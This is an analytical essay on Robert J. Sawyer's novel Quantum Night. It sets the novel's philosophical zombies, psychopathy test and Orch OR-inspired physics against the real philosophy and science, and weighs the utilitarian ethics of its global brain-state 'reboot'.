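# Robert J. Sawyer's Quantum Night: philosophical zombies, psychopaths and the moral weight of consciousness

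## Where the idea came from: zombies in philosophy and Sawyer's research before 2016

*Quantum Night* (2016) is a science-fiction thriller by the Canadian novelist Robert J. Sawyer. In the novel, most human beings have no consciousness, most of those who are conscious have no conscience, and a physical test can show which group a person belongs to. The narrator, Jim Marchuk, is an experimental psychologist at the University of Manitoba and a utilitarian, meaning he thinks the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being.

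Sawyer took the novel's psychopaths, who lack a conscience, from psychology, which has studied such people for decades. Its zombies, who lack consciousness, come from a thought experiment that philosophers devised to attack a theory about the mind.

### The philosophical zombie

A philosophical zombie is a being physically and behaviourally identical to a conscious person but with no experience at all. It has nothing in common with the shambling corpse of horror films. Imagine a woman and her zombie twin looking at a tomato. The twin's retina responds to the light, its brain sorts the signals, and its mouth says "red". Drop a hammer on its foot and it yells and limps. But no redness and no pain go with any of this. What the twin lacks is phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the being in question. (The "something it is like"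 wording became standard after Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay on what it is like to be a bat.)

The British philosopher Robert Kirk introduced the word "zombie" into the debate in 1974, in a paper called "Zombies v. Materialists". The paper argued against materialism, the view that the physical facts determine all other facts, including those about minds. If a perfect physical copy of a person could lack experience, the physical facts don't determine who has it. Kirk later changed his mind, and in a 2005 book he argued that the idea of a zombie is incoherent. By then the Australian philosopher David Chalmers had made the idea famous in *The Conscious Mind* (1996).

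In Chalmers's argument, P is a complete physical description of the world, down to the last particle, and Q is some truth about experience, such as that somebody is in pain.

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false. (This is the zombie case.)
2. Whatever is conceivable in this way is possible.
3. So it is possible for P to be true and Q false.
4. So P does not guarantee Q. The physical facts do not fix the facts of experience, and materialism is false.

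"Conceivable" here means that no contradiction turns up however carefully one thinks the case through, so a vague mental picture is not enough. "Possible" means only that there could have been a world with zombies in it. Chalmers does not believe that zombies exist, or that they could exist under the actual laws of nature, because he thinks those laws tie experience to the way a brain is organised. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that any real person is a zombie.

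The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attacked the idea for much of his career, denied the first step, that zombies are conceivable. He thought people who claim to conceive of one picture a person without experience but never think through everything that has to stay the same. The twin still monitors its own inner states, complains about last night's toothache, and sincerely declares that it is conscious. In a 1995 essay, Dennett compared this to imagining someone stripped of health whose every organ and bodily power still works perfectly. Health is nothing more than those workings, and he thought the same was true of consciousness.

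Chalmers thinks the comparison assumes what Dennett has to prove. "Health" means how well a body functions, so a full account of the functions leaves nothing out, but experience does not seem to be a function. Chalmers's lecture slides, *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*, separate the "easy problems" (how a system discriminates between stimuli, integrates information, controls behaviour and makes verbal reports) from the hard problem of why any physical process comes with experience. Finding a mechanism that performs the function solves an easy problem but not the hard one. In the 1996 book, he adds that anyone who calls zombies contradictory ought to be able to point to the contradiction, as one can with a married bachelor, but he and Dennett never settled the dispute.

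Many materialists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible. Someone ignorant of chemistry can conceive of water that isn't H₂O, yet water could not have been anything else. If pain is a brain process, zombies might likewise be conceivable but impossible. Chalmers replies that the ignorant person has conceived of something possible, a clear drinkable liquid with a different makeup, and wrongly called it water. He argues that this explanation doesn't apply to pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. When David Bourget and Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, more than a third said zombies were conceivable but impossible, about a quarter said they were possible, and roughly one in six said they were inconceivable.

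Whoever is right, neither behaviour nor a brain scan can reveal a zombie, because by definition its brain matches the original's atom for atom and it acts the same way. A poet's zombie twin writes the same poems, and a dissident's zombie twin is also a dissident. Anyone whom such a test can pick out is therefore not a zombie in Chalmers's sense. That rules out the novel's "p-zeds", who differ from other people in both brain state and behaviour.

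### Experience and moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others owe it consideration. Someone who smashes a parked car wrongs the owner but not the car. According to one influential view, this is because the owner has the capacity for experience and the car does not.

Peter Singer, the Australian utilitarian, gave the best-known version in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He argued that a schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does nothing against its interests because it has none, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being kicked because it will suffer. For Singer, a being has interests if it can suffer or enjoy, whatever its species or intelligence. This criterion has the uncomfortable implication that nobody harms the zombie twin when the hammer falls, because the twin screams but feels no pain.

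Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant instead base moral status on the ability to reason and to act on reasons, and a zombie twin at least appears to do that as well as its original. A person could therefore reject the step from "no experience" to "no moral claim". Marchuk is on Singer's side of the argument. In the opening chapters of *Quantum Night* (Sawyer, 2016), he faces hostile questions about abortion and infanticide on the witness stand, and starts a sentence with Singer's name before the prosecutor cuts him off.

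### From "Greener Grass" to *Quantum Night*

Sawyer wrote about consciousness long before *Quantum Night*. *Mindscan* (2005) is about copying minds into artificial bodies, and in the WWW trilogy, which began with *Wake*, the World Wide Web becomes conscious. In his November 2009 blog post *Toward a Science of Consciousness*, Sawyer (2009) wrote that when people ask which scientific topic fascinates him most, he usually answers consciousness studies. He described the puzzle in nearly Nagel's words, as the question of why it is like something to be alive.

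Two encounters that year fed into the novel. The earlier was with the Canadian Light Source in Saskatoon, the national synchrotron, which drives electrons round a ring to produce intense light for studying materials. In an Apex interview titled *Quantum Night*, Sawyer told Andrea Johnson (2017) that he was on a book tour with the novelist Robert Charles Wilson when their publicist asked whether they wanted to see anything in town. Both named the synchrotron. Jeff Cutler, the scientist who showed them round, wanted to keep up the contact with science fiction, and Sawyer suggested a writer-in-residence, which Cutler had never heard of. Sawyer spent the summer of 2009 there as the first one. They had an implicit understanding that he might put the place in a book if it fitted, and when he came to write *Quantum Night* he needed a particle accelerator.

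The other encounter was a five-hour dinner at a Los Angeles pub that November with Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona. Hameroff and the physicist Roger Penrose had proposed that consciousness arises from quantum events inside cells. Sawyer had alluded to their work in earlier novels but had never met Hameroff. Hameroff and his programme committee then invited Sawyer to give a keynote at their conference in Tucson the following April.

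By 2010 Sawyer was planning a book to follow his WWW trilogy, with the working title "Greener Grass". He told Nick DiChario in *Robert J. Sawyer*, an interview for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, that it would juxtapose philosophers' zombies with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In that interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Sawyer kept the zombies in *Quantum Night*, but for the quantum half he turned to Penrose and Hameroff. He told Johnson that he drew on their work for the novel's levels of consciousness. This was a substantial change, because their theory requires quantum possibilities to collapse into a single outcome, and in many-worlds no collapse occurs.

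The change was also slow, and two other novels, *Triggers* and *Red Planet Blues*, came out first. Sawyer told SFFWorld's *Robert J Sawyer Interview* that he spent a year solely on additional research for *Quantum Night*, and the finished book lists fifty-one nonfiction works he consulted. He told Jean Marie Ward, in *Robert J. Sawyer*, that the whole job took three years.

Sawyer also gave Ward a different account, in which he started with evil as a topic and looked for any science of it. He said that fantasy is full of evil as an elemental force, but that there is little about it in science fiction. His search turned up more material than he could use, from neuroscience, psychology and game theory. This account is hard to reconcile with the 2010 plan if the book had a single origin. More likely, he had the idea of using zombies first and found a role for them through his research into evil.

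Sawyer made a serious effort to get the details right. He told SFFWorld that Chalmers, Hameroff and the Oxford psychologist Kevin Dutton, an authority on psychopathy, all read the entire manuscript and commented on it, as did two scientists from the synchrotron, four clinical psychologists, a psychiatrist and a neurologist. Their involvement does not mean that they accept the premise, and Sawyer does not say that they do. He gave Chalmers too much credit for more or less inventing the philosophical zombie, since Kirk had used the idea two decades before *The Conscious Mind*.

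Sawyer's accounts of his Tucson talks don't agree with each other. The 2010 keynote is certain. The *Program Outline* (2010) of Toward a Science of Consciousness lists him speaking on "Science Fiction and Consciousness" on Saturday 17 April, two days after a keynote by Chalmers, who according to Sawyer also introduced him. In a 2017 interview with Carl Slaughter for the fan-news site File 770, Sawyer called that talk the first of two in Tucson, but he also mentioned Hameroff inviting him to speak about the book there "in 2013". The University of Arizona's *The Science of Consciousness* lists the 2013 conference in Agra, India, and the Tucson meetings fall in even years.

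His other talk was in April 2016, weeks after the novel was published. The Science of Consciousness' *Index to Concurrent Sessions* (2016) lists him in a session on time and consciousness, with the same title as before and a twenty-minute slot, so it was not a keynote. The Science of Consciousness' *Pre-Conference Workshop Program* (2016) also lists him for a workshop on consciousness and the arts on 25 April. Either "2013" is a mistake for 2016 or it is the year Hameroff asked him.

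### The premise and the theme

Sawyer says that he works out what he wants to say before he has a story or characters. He told SFFWorld that the premise of *Quantum Night* is that most human beings have no inner life and that most of those who do have no conscience. He told Slaughter that the share without an inner life is four-sevenths. Fewer than half of the remaining three-sevenths would then have a conscience, or at most about a fifth of humanity.

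"Inner life" has more than one meaning here. In the 2009 blog post, Sawyer was interested in phenomenal consciousness. By 2017 he was telling Slaughter that he mostly uses "consciousness" to mean self-awareness and self-reflection, and that the unconscious majority in the novel cannot think Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" and understand it. A creature can have phenomenal consciousness without self-reflection. A mouse presumably feels pain and has never reflected on its own thoughts, and for Singer the pain is enough to make it count morally. Sawyer also told Slaughter that the whole notion behind Chalmers's zombies is whether other people have minds or only appear to. That is the old problem of other minds, whereas Chalmers built his argument to show that physics leaves experience out.

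Sawyer also drew on politics. He complained to SFFWorld that people write endlessly about what is wrong with tyrants but have added little about their followers since Hannah Arendt's *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), with its phrase "the banality of evil". He told Ward that a follower is like a bird in a flock, which averages its neighbours' directions and goes that way without thinking. This idea of the unthinking follower brought zombies into a book about evil, but the link between the two is the weakest part of the premise. Arendt accused Adolf Eichmann of failing to think about what he was doing; she did not suggest that he had no experiences. People who go along with a crowd are often afraid of standing out, and fear is an experience. The premise that such people are zombies is Sawyer's own guess about conformity, and the philosophy of zombies does not support it.

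The novel's theme is that humanity has told itself a pernicious lie, that human nature cannot change. Near the start, Marchuk shows his class photographs of guards torturing prisoners and asks what the students can learn from them. One replies, "You can't change human nature." Sawyer told Slaughter that he objects to the saying because it works as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for racists, sexists and militarists, who can plead that things have always been this way.

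Sawyer told Slaughter that the book is "quite literally about changing human nature". He gets from the premise to this theme by a method he teaches his writing students, which is to treat as literal something people mean only as a metaphor. In the novel, most people lack consciousness or conscience because of the physical state of their brains. This seems at first to support the student, because it makes human nature look fixed, and Marchuk argues much the same in court in Atlanta when he says that a murderer who is a psychopath could not help himself. But a physical intervention might alter that state, so it is also conceivable to turn the murderer into somebody else.

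The literal version of the claim and the ordinary one need different evidence. When Sawyer speaks for himself, he means that people can give up old prejudices and find better ways to resolve conflicts, and history has examples of this happening without anyone's brain being altered. He told Ward that the great majority will follow the crowd unless someone makes them alert to the danger. This hope that people can be persuaded fits poorly with the novel's premise, since a person who can only follow the neighbours could at best join a better crowd.

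## The 2016 novel: two tests and three kinds of people

The murderer in the Atlanta trial is Devin Becker, a guard at a prison in Savannah who drowned a prisoner in a cell sink. His lawyers expect a conviction because there is security-camera video, but they hope to spare him the death penalty by persuading the jury that he is a psychopath. They hire Marchuk because he has invented a new test for psychopathy. During cross-examination, the prosecutor hands Marchuk a Winnipeg newspaper article from March 2001 that names his grandfather as a guard at the Nazi death camp at Sobibor. Marchuk doesn't remember any of this. When he calls his sister, she tells him the whole family has known for years.

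In a later chapter, which appeared as an excerpt before publication, Marchuk goes through old headlines and discovers that he remembers nothing from the first half of 2001. He blames a stabbing in Calgary early on New Year's Day, when his heart stopped. But the hospital has no record of a stabbing, only of a minor operation that February, and the stabbing never happened. Marchuk had been a subject in Project Lucidity, a Pentagon-funded experiment run by his old teacher Menno Warkentin and an engineer, Dominic Adler. They wanted a helmet that could pick up the words soldiers say silently to themselves. Marchuk's inner voice interfered as background noise, and their efforts to overcome it left him without consciousness. Some months later he became a psychopath, and while he was one he killed Adler and blinded Warkentin. A device in the laboratory then moved him into a state with a conscience.

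Kayla Huron, Marchuk's girlfriend during the lost months, is now a quantum physicist. She and her research partner, Victoria Chen, work at the Canadian Light Source, and they have found a way to sort people by the quantum state of their brains. Meanwhile, riots spread across Canada after the Winnipeg Jets lose the Stanley Cup final. The American president, Quinton Carroway, uses the riots as an excuse to invade, and Vladimir Putin plans to do the same. Marchuk comes to believe that the two tests, his and Huron's, explain both the mobs and the leaders.

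### The goggles

Marchuk's test takes ten seconds. The subject puts on modified ophthalmologist's goggles and stares at a dot while sensors track the eyes. Most people's eyes make tiny involuntary movements, called microsaccades, when they look steadily at something. In the novel, psychopaths' eyes do not, which gives them their unnerving stare and lets them notice a brief look of fear on a victim's face.

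The established test for psychopathy, both in the novel and outside it, is the Hare Psychopathy Checklist. A trained assessor interviews the subject, reads their records, and scores them 0, 1 or 2 on each of twenty traits, such as pathological lying and lack of remorse. The maximum score is 40, and 30 or more counts as psychopathy. The prosecution's expert gives Becker 17 and the defence's gives him 31. Marchuk tells the court that he can't explain the 14-point gap, but that the goggles can settle whether Becker is a psychopath.

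He describes his evidence to his sister Heather over dinner. Of fifty people who had all scored thirty-two or more on the checklist, forty-eight made no microsaccades. When she asks about the other two, he replies, "Not psychopaths; I'm convinced of it." He also tells her that his technique produces no false positives.

If the checklist was right about all fifty, the goggles detected 96 per cent of the psychopaths, an excellent result for any psychological test. But Marchuk wants it to be perfect. He uses the checklist to pick out his psychopaths, yet where the two results differ, he trusts the goggles. By that rule he could not have got a bad result. If only thirty of the fifty had lacked microsaccades, he could have declared the other twenty normal.

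The claim about false positives has nothing behind it at all. A false positive is somebody who isn't a psychopath but whom the test marks as one, so to count them Marchuk would have to test people who aren't psychopaths, and his fifty were all supposed to be. In the opening chapters, the one ordinary person whose eyes he reports checking is the actor Anthony Hopkins, in a high-resolution copy of *The Silence of the Lambs*. (He is also sure that Hitler made no microsaccades, although he admits that no footage is sharp enough to show it.)

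Even if he had tested a hundred ordinary people and found microsaccades in every one, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. At that rate, if 1.2 per cent of the population are psychopaths, testing 10,000 people with the goggles would correctly identify about 115 of the 120 psychopaths and wrongly flag nearly 300 others. Becker isn't a random member of the public, but he is still a poor case for the test, because everyone in the study scored at least thirty-two and even the defence's own expert gave him only thirty-one.

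Real forensic experts show a bias that would explain the fourteen points. In 2013 the psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid more than a hundred of them to score the same case files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores on Hare's checklist. In Becker's trial the defence wants a high score, but the same bias would produce it.

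The eye-movement finding appears to be Sawyer's invention, and real research on microsaccades casts doubt on it. Marchuk says that nobody can fake them because the smallest deliberate eye movement is much bigger. In the 1960s and 1970s, Robert Steinman and his colleagues found that practised subjects could make deliberate movements about as small as microsaccades, and could largely suppress microsaccades when told to hold their eyes still. Other researchers found that people make fewer of them while threading a needle or aiming a rifle, so the goggles might wrongly identify a steady-eyed marksman as a psychopath.

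The "psychopathic stare" has a little more support. In 2021 Aparna Gullapalli, Kent Kiehl and colleagues analysed video of interviews with prisoners and found that men with higher checklist scores tended to hold their heads stiller. This was a correlation across a range of scores, and the study measured head movement, not eye movement. Other studies have found that psychopathic offenders look at people's eyes less than other offenders do, which is hard to reconcile with Hannibal Lecter's fixed stare. Marchuk also cites a real 2009 study, co-authored by Angela Book, in which men with more psychopathic traits were better at telling who had been a victim in the past. Those men watched videos of people walking, and in a follow-up with prison inmates the cue was the way people walked. Sawyer moved the cue to the face, where a steady gaze would help.

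Heather objects that there must be a spectrum. Marchuk answers that life is digital, because the genetic code has four letters, and that a person either is or isn't a psychopath. This is a bad argument, because height depends on the same four letters and varies continuously. In 1994 Grant Harris and colleagues found signs of a distinct class of psychopaths among 653 Canadian offenders, so Marchuk's view once had respectable support. But in 2007 Jean-Pierre Guay and colleagues, including Robert Hare himself, looked for such a class in the checklist scores of nearly 5,000 offenders and found a continuum. Most later studies have also found one. The cutoff of thirty is a convention, and a man who scores thirty-one is much more like one who scores twenty-nine than one who scores forty.

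### The beam

Huron explains the other test to Marchuk over dinner. Chen had built a system to detect superposition, in which a particle is in a combination of possible states at once. She wanted to know how plants maintain superposition at room temperature during photosynthesis, and Huron persuaded her to try the equipment on people. They found superposition in human brains. The botany was reasonable when Sawyer began his research, since a 2007 experiment had seemed to show long-lasting quantum effects in photosynthesis. In 2017, Hong-Guang Duan and colleagues measured these effects at ordinary temperatures and found that they died away within about 60 femtoseconds (60 millionths of a billionth of a second), too fast to help the plant.

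Accounts of the novel differ over whether the beam counts microtubules (protein tubes inside cells) or electrons. In some plot summaries, one, two or three microtubules are in superposition. Binkley (2016), in *Quantum Night by Robert Sawyer*, a review for the *Ottawa Review of Books*, says the test measures electrons. So does the blogger Wyrd Smythe, whose account is the most detailed and says the result depends on how many electrons are in superposition in each lobe of the microtubules. Electrons also make better sense, because a brain has vast numbers of microtubules and it would be odd if only three mattered.

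| State | Electrons in superposition | Share of humanity | Out of seven billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1: p-zeds | one | 4/7 (57%) | four billion |
| Q2: psychopaths | two | 2/7 (29%) | two billion |
| Q3: conscious, with a conscience ("quicks") | three | 1/7 (14%) | one billion |
| Classical state: coma, some anaesthetics | none | temporary or rare | not counted |

People keep their waking state when they sleep. The characters round the world's population down to seven billion so that their figures add up, though it was closer to eight billion by 2020, when the novel is set.

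The novel's figure for psychopaths, two-sevenths of the population, is far too high. In 2021 Ana Sanz-García and colleagues combined studies of the general adult population and found a rate of 4.5 per cent, or 1.2 per cent if they counted only studies that used Hare's checklist. The novel's figure is about six times the higher estimate and twenty-four times the lower. Sawyer told Johnson that psychopaths are "ubiquitous", and that the ideal surgeon or chief executive is one. Marchuk relied on the checklist to validate his goggles, which weakens any defence of the novel that says clever psychopaths fool the checklist. Andrea McDowell, reviewing the book on Goodreads in 2019, asked how society could have worked for millennia if only one person in seven was capable of cooperating or interested in it. She overstates the case a little, since selfish people can cooperate when it benefits them,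 but her question is fair for a world where so few people would cooperate otherwise.

### The physics behind the beam

Huron names her inspiration as the theory of Penrose and Hameroff, known as Orch OR (for "orchestrated objective reduction"). According to *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review from 2026, its core claim is that superpositions build up among tubulins, the proteins that make up microtubules, until they reach a threshold and collapse. Each collapse brings a moment of experience. The time to collapse is

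t = ℏ / E_G

where ℏ is the reduced Planck constant and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the separated masses. The more matter there is in superposition, the sooner it collapses. Hameroff and Penrose originally set t at 25 milliseconds, to match brain waves that occur forty times a second and go with consciousness. That requires about twenty billion tubulins, a few thousand neurons' worth.

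Sawyer's version nearly reverses this. In Orch OR, the superposition is only a preparation, which *Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness* (2025) describes as "pre-conscious processing", and a moment of experience occurs when it collapses. In the novel, a person stays in superposition for years, and collapse means coma. If Orch OR is true, a brain that stayed in superposition as steadily as Marchuk's would never have an experience. The theory also has no levels of one, two and three electrons, and it doesn't address conscience. In the comments under his post, Smythe points out that Sawyer's lasting, brain-wide states are fictional and don't come from Penrose and Hameroff.

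The novel and orchestrated objective reduction are most alike in how they treat anaesthesia. According to *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (2025), anaesthetics bind to tubulin in the regions that are supposed to support quantum coherence. If they stop superpositions from building up, the orchestrated collapses stop too, and so does experience. In the novel, too, an anaesthetised brain has no superposition.

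Orch OR remains a minority theory. The standard objection is that a warm, wet brain destroys superpositions too quickly. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that superpositions in microtubules last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which is some 250 billion times too short. Hameroff and two colleagues recalculated and got ten to a hundred microseconds, which is still at least 250 times too short.

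The best recent case for Orch OR is Wiest (2025), *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*. His laboratory had given rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and the rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under anaesthetic gas. This is decent evidence that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, but a drug could act on them by ordinary chemistry. Wiest also thinks there is direct evidence of quantum entanglement in the living human brain. But *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a review from March 2026, finds no demonstration of quantum processing by microtubules in a living organism, and no good support for long-lived coherence at body temperature. A more direct experiment would test the prediction in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (October 2026) that anaesthetics at clinical doses should reversibly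 weaken a particular pattern of fluorescence in microtubules. Nobody has yet reported that result, which would support Orch OR but not the three Q states.

### What the beam can't read

Even if every brain did have one, two or three electrons in superposition, Huron and Chen could not learn from the number what it was like to be the person on the table. They infer what each state means from how their subjects behave. This is sensible enough for Q2, because psychologists have other ways to identify a psychopath and can compare the results. But there is no independent measure of whether someone in the Q1 state has experiences.

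Marchuk has been a p-zed and come back, but he can report only a gap in his memory, which doesn't show that he had no experiences during that time. Patients under the sedative midazolam can talk, follow instructions and complain of pain, and remember none of it the next day. During the period he can't remember, Marchuk took a university course in science fiction and submitted an essay on a novel about a biomedical engineer who finds proof of the soul, which is the plot of Sawyer's own *The Terminal Experiment*. This would mean that a p-zed can write literary criticism, unless Marchuk bought the essay, as Warkentin suggests he might have.

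That makes it hard to think of p-zeds as birds in a flock. The blogger Vibber, who enjoyed the book, objected that flocking can't explain the range of things four-sevenths of humanity do. The unsigned review *Quantum Night by Robert J. Sawyer* (2016) attributed trend-following to dullness instead of a lack of consciousness. Gullible people can still feel pain, but Sawyer moves between gullibility and a lack of consciousness without remarking on the difference. He told SciFi Fantasy Network that a philosopher's zombie seems conscious but has "no inner life", and in the same answer described his zombies as easily swayed because they have no critical faculties.

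Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which Marchuk cites in court, show the trouble with treating conformity as a fixed trait. Milgram told volunteers to give what they believed were electric shocks to a man in the next room, and 65 per cent went to the highest setting, a share close to the novel's four-sevenths. When volunteers had to press the man's hand onto the shock plate themselves, only 30 per cent did so. The same sort of people obeyed or refused depending on the situation. Many who obeyed also sweated, trembled and stammered, which one would not expect of people without consciousness. Sawyer told Johnson that people in crowds do things they would never do alone. This too counts against his premise, because joining a crowd doesn't change a person's Q state.

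Since p-zeds differ physically from everyone else, they have no bearing on Chalmers's argument. A materialist could accept that p-zeds exist and still say that experience depends on the physical state of the brain.

In *Attack of the (Philosophical) Zombies!* (Examined Worlds, 2016), a philosophy professor who reviews science fiction notes that the novel's characters believe they can identify p-zeds by their behavior, and blame them for mobs and creationism. The professor objects that if lacking consciousness made a visible difference, people would fall into visibly different kinds, and they are too much alike for that. The professor concludes that either all or nearly all of us are conscious, or none of us is. Sawyer could avoid this objection by making p-zeds behave exactly like everyone else, but then Huron and Chen would have no grounds for calling them unconscious. The objection doesn't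 prove that everyone has experiences, but it leaves the premise without evidence whether or not p-zeds behave differently.

A more charitable reading accepts what Sawyer told Slaughter, that p-zeds lack self-awareness. They might still feel a great deal without ever reflecting on it, just as a two-year-old who would presumably fail Sawyer's Descartes test can still feel the pain of a grazed knee. This would make p-zeds almost the opposite of Chalmers's zombies, which feel nothing but can perform every function of self-reflection, even writing a book on Descartes. The novel's fourth state introduces another meaning of consciousness, the medical one, in which a person is conscious if awake and responsive. P-zeds are conscious in this sense unless they are in a coma or under anaesthetic.

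The novel's p-zeds seem mainly to lack an inner voice. The unsigned review describes them as people without one, while psychopaths have one that never raises a moral objection. Project Lucidity tried to overcome an inner voice. Real people differ in how much inner speech they have. Christopher Heavey and Russell Hurlburt gave thirty students beepers that went off at random, and asked them to note what was in their minds at that moment. Inner speech turned up in about a quarter of the samples, but some students reported it most of the time and others never. In 2024 Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan compared adults who reported a great deal of inner speech with adults who reported very little. The second group did worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of two pictures rhymed, but about as well on other tasks. People with little or no inner speech are the nearest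 real people to the novel's p-zeds, but they still describe mental images, feelings and the look of things around them, so they do have experiences.

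## The novel's moral choice: who counts, and who may be changed

Marchuk has to tell the court in Atlanta whose lives he thinks matter. The prosecutor, Belinda Dickerson, asks why he opposes the death penalty, and he gives two arguments from Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism: executing people costs more than imprisoning them for life, and a mistaken execution can't be undone. Dickerson then makes him read aloud from his own book on utilitarian ethics. In one passage he argues that abortion is perhaps obligatory when the child would have an unhappy, pain-filled life, and in another he extends the argument to "merciful release" after birth. When she demands a yes or no on whether it is ever right to kill a child already born, he says yes.

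Dickerson wants the jury to see Marchuk as a man who would spare a murderer and kill a baby. The two positions are consistent because Marchuk, in the passages Sawyer wrote for Marchuk's book, ranks lives by their mental capacities. He puts people above chimpanzees because people are better at anticipating future happiness, and anticipation is itself a pleasure. He puts chimpanzees above mice. To avoid favouring his own species, he applies the same scale to human beings. Killing Becker therefore destroys more than killing a newborn, who can't yet plan or look forward to anything as Becker can.

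The scale has a harsher result later in the novel, when Marchuk's sister Heather, a corporate litigator, turns out to be a p-zed. If p-zeds have no inner life, she ranks below a mouse on the scale.

### Blame and moral status

When Becker's lawyer first telephones Marchuk, he quotes a line from Marchuk's blog: "you can't execute someone for being who they are." This is an odd thing for a utilitarian to write, because if executing psychopaths saved enough lives, it wouldn't matter that they couldn't help what they did. Marchuk got the idea from Clarence Darrow's 1924 defence of Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, two rich students who had killed a boy for the thrill of it. He tells Becker that psychopathy, like a brain tumour, is a physical condition and so should reduce a killer's responsibility.

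Sawyer seems to agree about the physical part. In *Robert J. Sawyer on Psychopaths, Adaptations, and the State of Publishing*, he told O'Connell that psychopathy is "a physically definable phenomenon". But every trait has some basis in the brain, kindness included, so a physical basis can't be an excuse by itself. It matters more whether psychopaths can tell that what they do is wrong. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair found that psychopathic offenders didn't distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Some philosophers concluded that psychopaths are not responsible for their crimes. But Blair's subjects may have called everything seriously wrong to make a good impression. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed that incentive by telling 109 prison inmates how many of the acts on a list were moral wrongs. Inmates with higher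 overall psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as the others, which makes a blanket excuse for psychopaths hard to defend.

Real judges give Marchuk's argument a little weight. Also in 2012, Lisa Aspinwall and colleagues sent 181 American judges an invented case of a violent psychopath. Judges who read expert testimony about the biological causes of psychopathy sentenced him to an average of 12.8 years, and the others sentenced him to 13.9. In the novel, the argument fails and the court sentences Becker to death.

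Whether psychopaths are to blame is a separate matter from what other people owe them. A baby, for example, can be wronged even though nobody holds it responsible for anything. The novel's psychopaths are conscious, so they can suffer, and they have plans that others can ruin. There are two billion of them, so they can't all be murderers, and Marchuk jokes to Heather that some psychopaths do no harm. If he is right that they can't help what they are, they don't deserve to lose anything for being psychopaths.

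Sawyer's *Reading Group Guide* for the novel asks how Marchuk, who killed Adler and blinded Warkentin, is any less guilty than Becker. By Marchuk's own testimony, he is no less guilty, since both men were psychopaths when they killed and Marchuk was just lucky to have a conscience afterward.

### The reboot in numbers

Near the end of the novel, with American troops in Canada and Russia about to intervene, Marchuk uses his technique to show that Carroway and Putin are both psychopaths. He asks Huron whether they could be given a conscience. She tells him that the synchrotron, at full power, could change the brain state of everyone on Earth at once. Each such "reboot" moves everyone on by one state. P-zeds become psychopaths, psychopaths acquire a conscience, and people with a conscience become p-zeds. McDowell describes the same loop in her Goodreads review, and the characters' fates fit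 it. In billions of people:

| | P-zeds | Psychopaths | People with a conscience | All conscious people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| After one reboot | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| After two reboots | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A third reboot would return everyone to where they started.

Huron thinks two reboots would be best, but she refuses to help because she believes her young daughter Ryan has a conscience and would end up a psychopath. Marchuk turns to Chen, who admits she lied about Ryan's test. Ryan is a p-zed, so two reboots would give her a conscience. Warkentin volunteers to keep the machine running despite a lethal dose of radiation. The plan works, and Marchuk, Huron and Chen become psychopaths.

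If the aim were to have as many conscious people as possible, Marchuk should have stopped after one reboot, with six billion. One reboot would also have given Carroway and Putin the consciences he wanted for them, whereas two turn them into p-zeds. But it would have left four billion psychopaths, so the preference for two reboots has to rest on how a conscience changes the way people treat each other. For a utilitarian who gives p-zeds no weight, two reboots are better only if the five billion conscious lives that result are, on average, more than a fifth better than the six billion after one. That seems likely enough, since two-thirds of the six billion would be psychopaths, against one-fifth of the five billion.

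The unsigned review *Quantum Night by Robert J. Sawyer* describes the dilemma as whether to turn psychopaths into non-psychopaths if doing so makes a smaller number of good people psychopaths. A reader on the site Worlds Without End likewise weighs the 60 per cent who improve against the best 15 per cent, who become sociopaths. Both summaries leave out the larger harm, which is that two billion psychopaths become p-zeds. How bad that is for them depends on what p-zeds are.

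### If p-zeds feel nothing

Smythe accepts the novel's premise that p-zeds have no conscious experience. If so, becoming one is as bad for a person as a permanent coma, even if the body still goes to work. The reboot ends conscious experience for two billion people and begins it for four billion others. The remaining billion, who were already conscious, stay conscious but lose their consciences.

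A utilitarian can call this a good trade only if new lives can make up for old ones. Singer discussed this idea, known as replaceability, in *Practical Ethics*, a book on the novel's reading list. If only total happiness matters, a farmer who painlessly kills a happy animal and breeds an equally happy one in its place has done nothing wrong. Singer was prepared to accept this for animals with no sense of their own future and, most controversially, for some disabled newborns. He did not accept it for self-aware beings, because they want to go on living and a replacement does not satisfy that want. Psychopaths are self-aware, so they are not replaceable under this rule.

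Marchuk's book is less careful. He writes there that the world's joy can grow in only two ways, by making existing people happier or by adding people who will probably be happy. That counts four billion newly conscious people as a straightforward gain. (Singer himself later came round to a utilitarianism based on pleasure and pain alone, which makes his exception for self-aware beings harder to defend.)

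All this assumes that someone who feels nothing has no moral claim. Chalmers, the best-known defender of zombies, tests that assumption in *Sentience and Moral Status* by imagining a runaway trolley that will kill either one conscious human or five zombies. A zombie here can be any unconscious being as close to a human as possible, so the case covers p-zeds. Many people would save the human, and so would Chalmers. He then considers a choice between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of humanoid zombies. People disagree about this case, and he finds his own intuitions unclear. In practice he would kill the chicken, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens would justify saving a thousand zombies over one chicken.

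Huron and Chen should be at least as cautious, since they have only inferred that p-zeds feel nothing. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that p-zeds count fully, four billion of them deserve as much weight as four million ordinary people.

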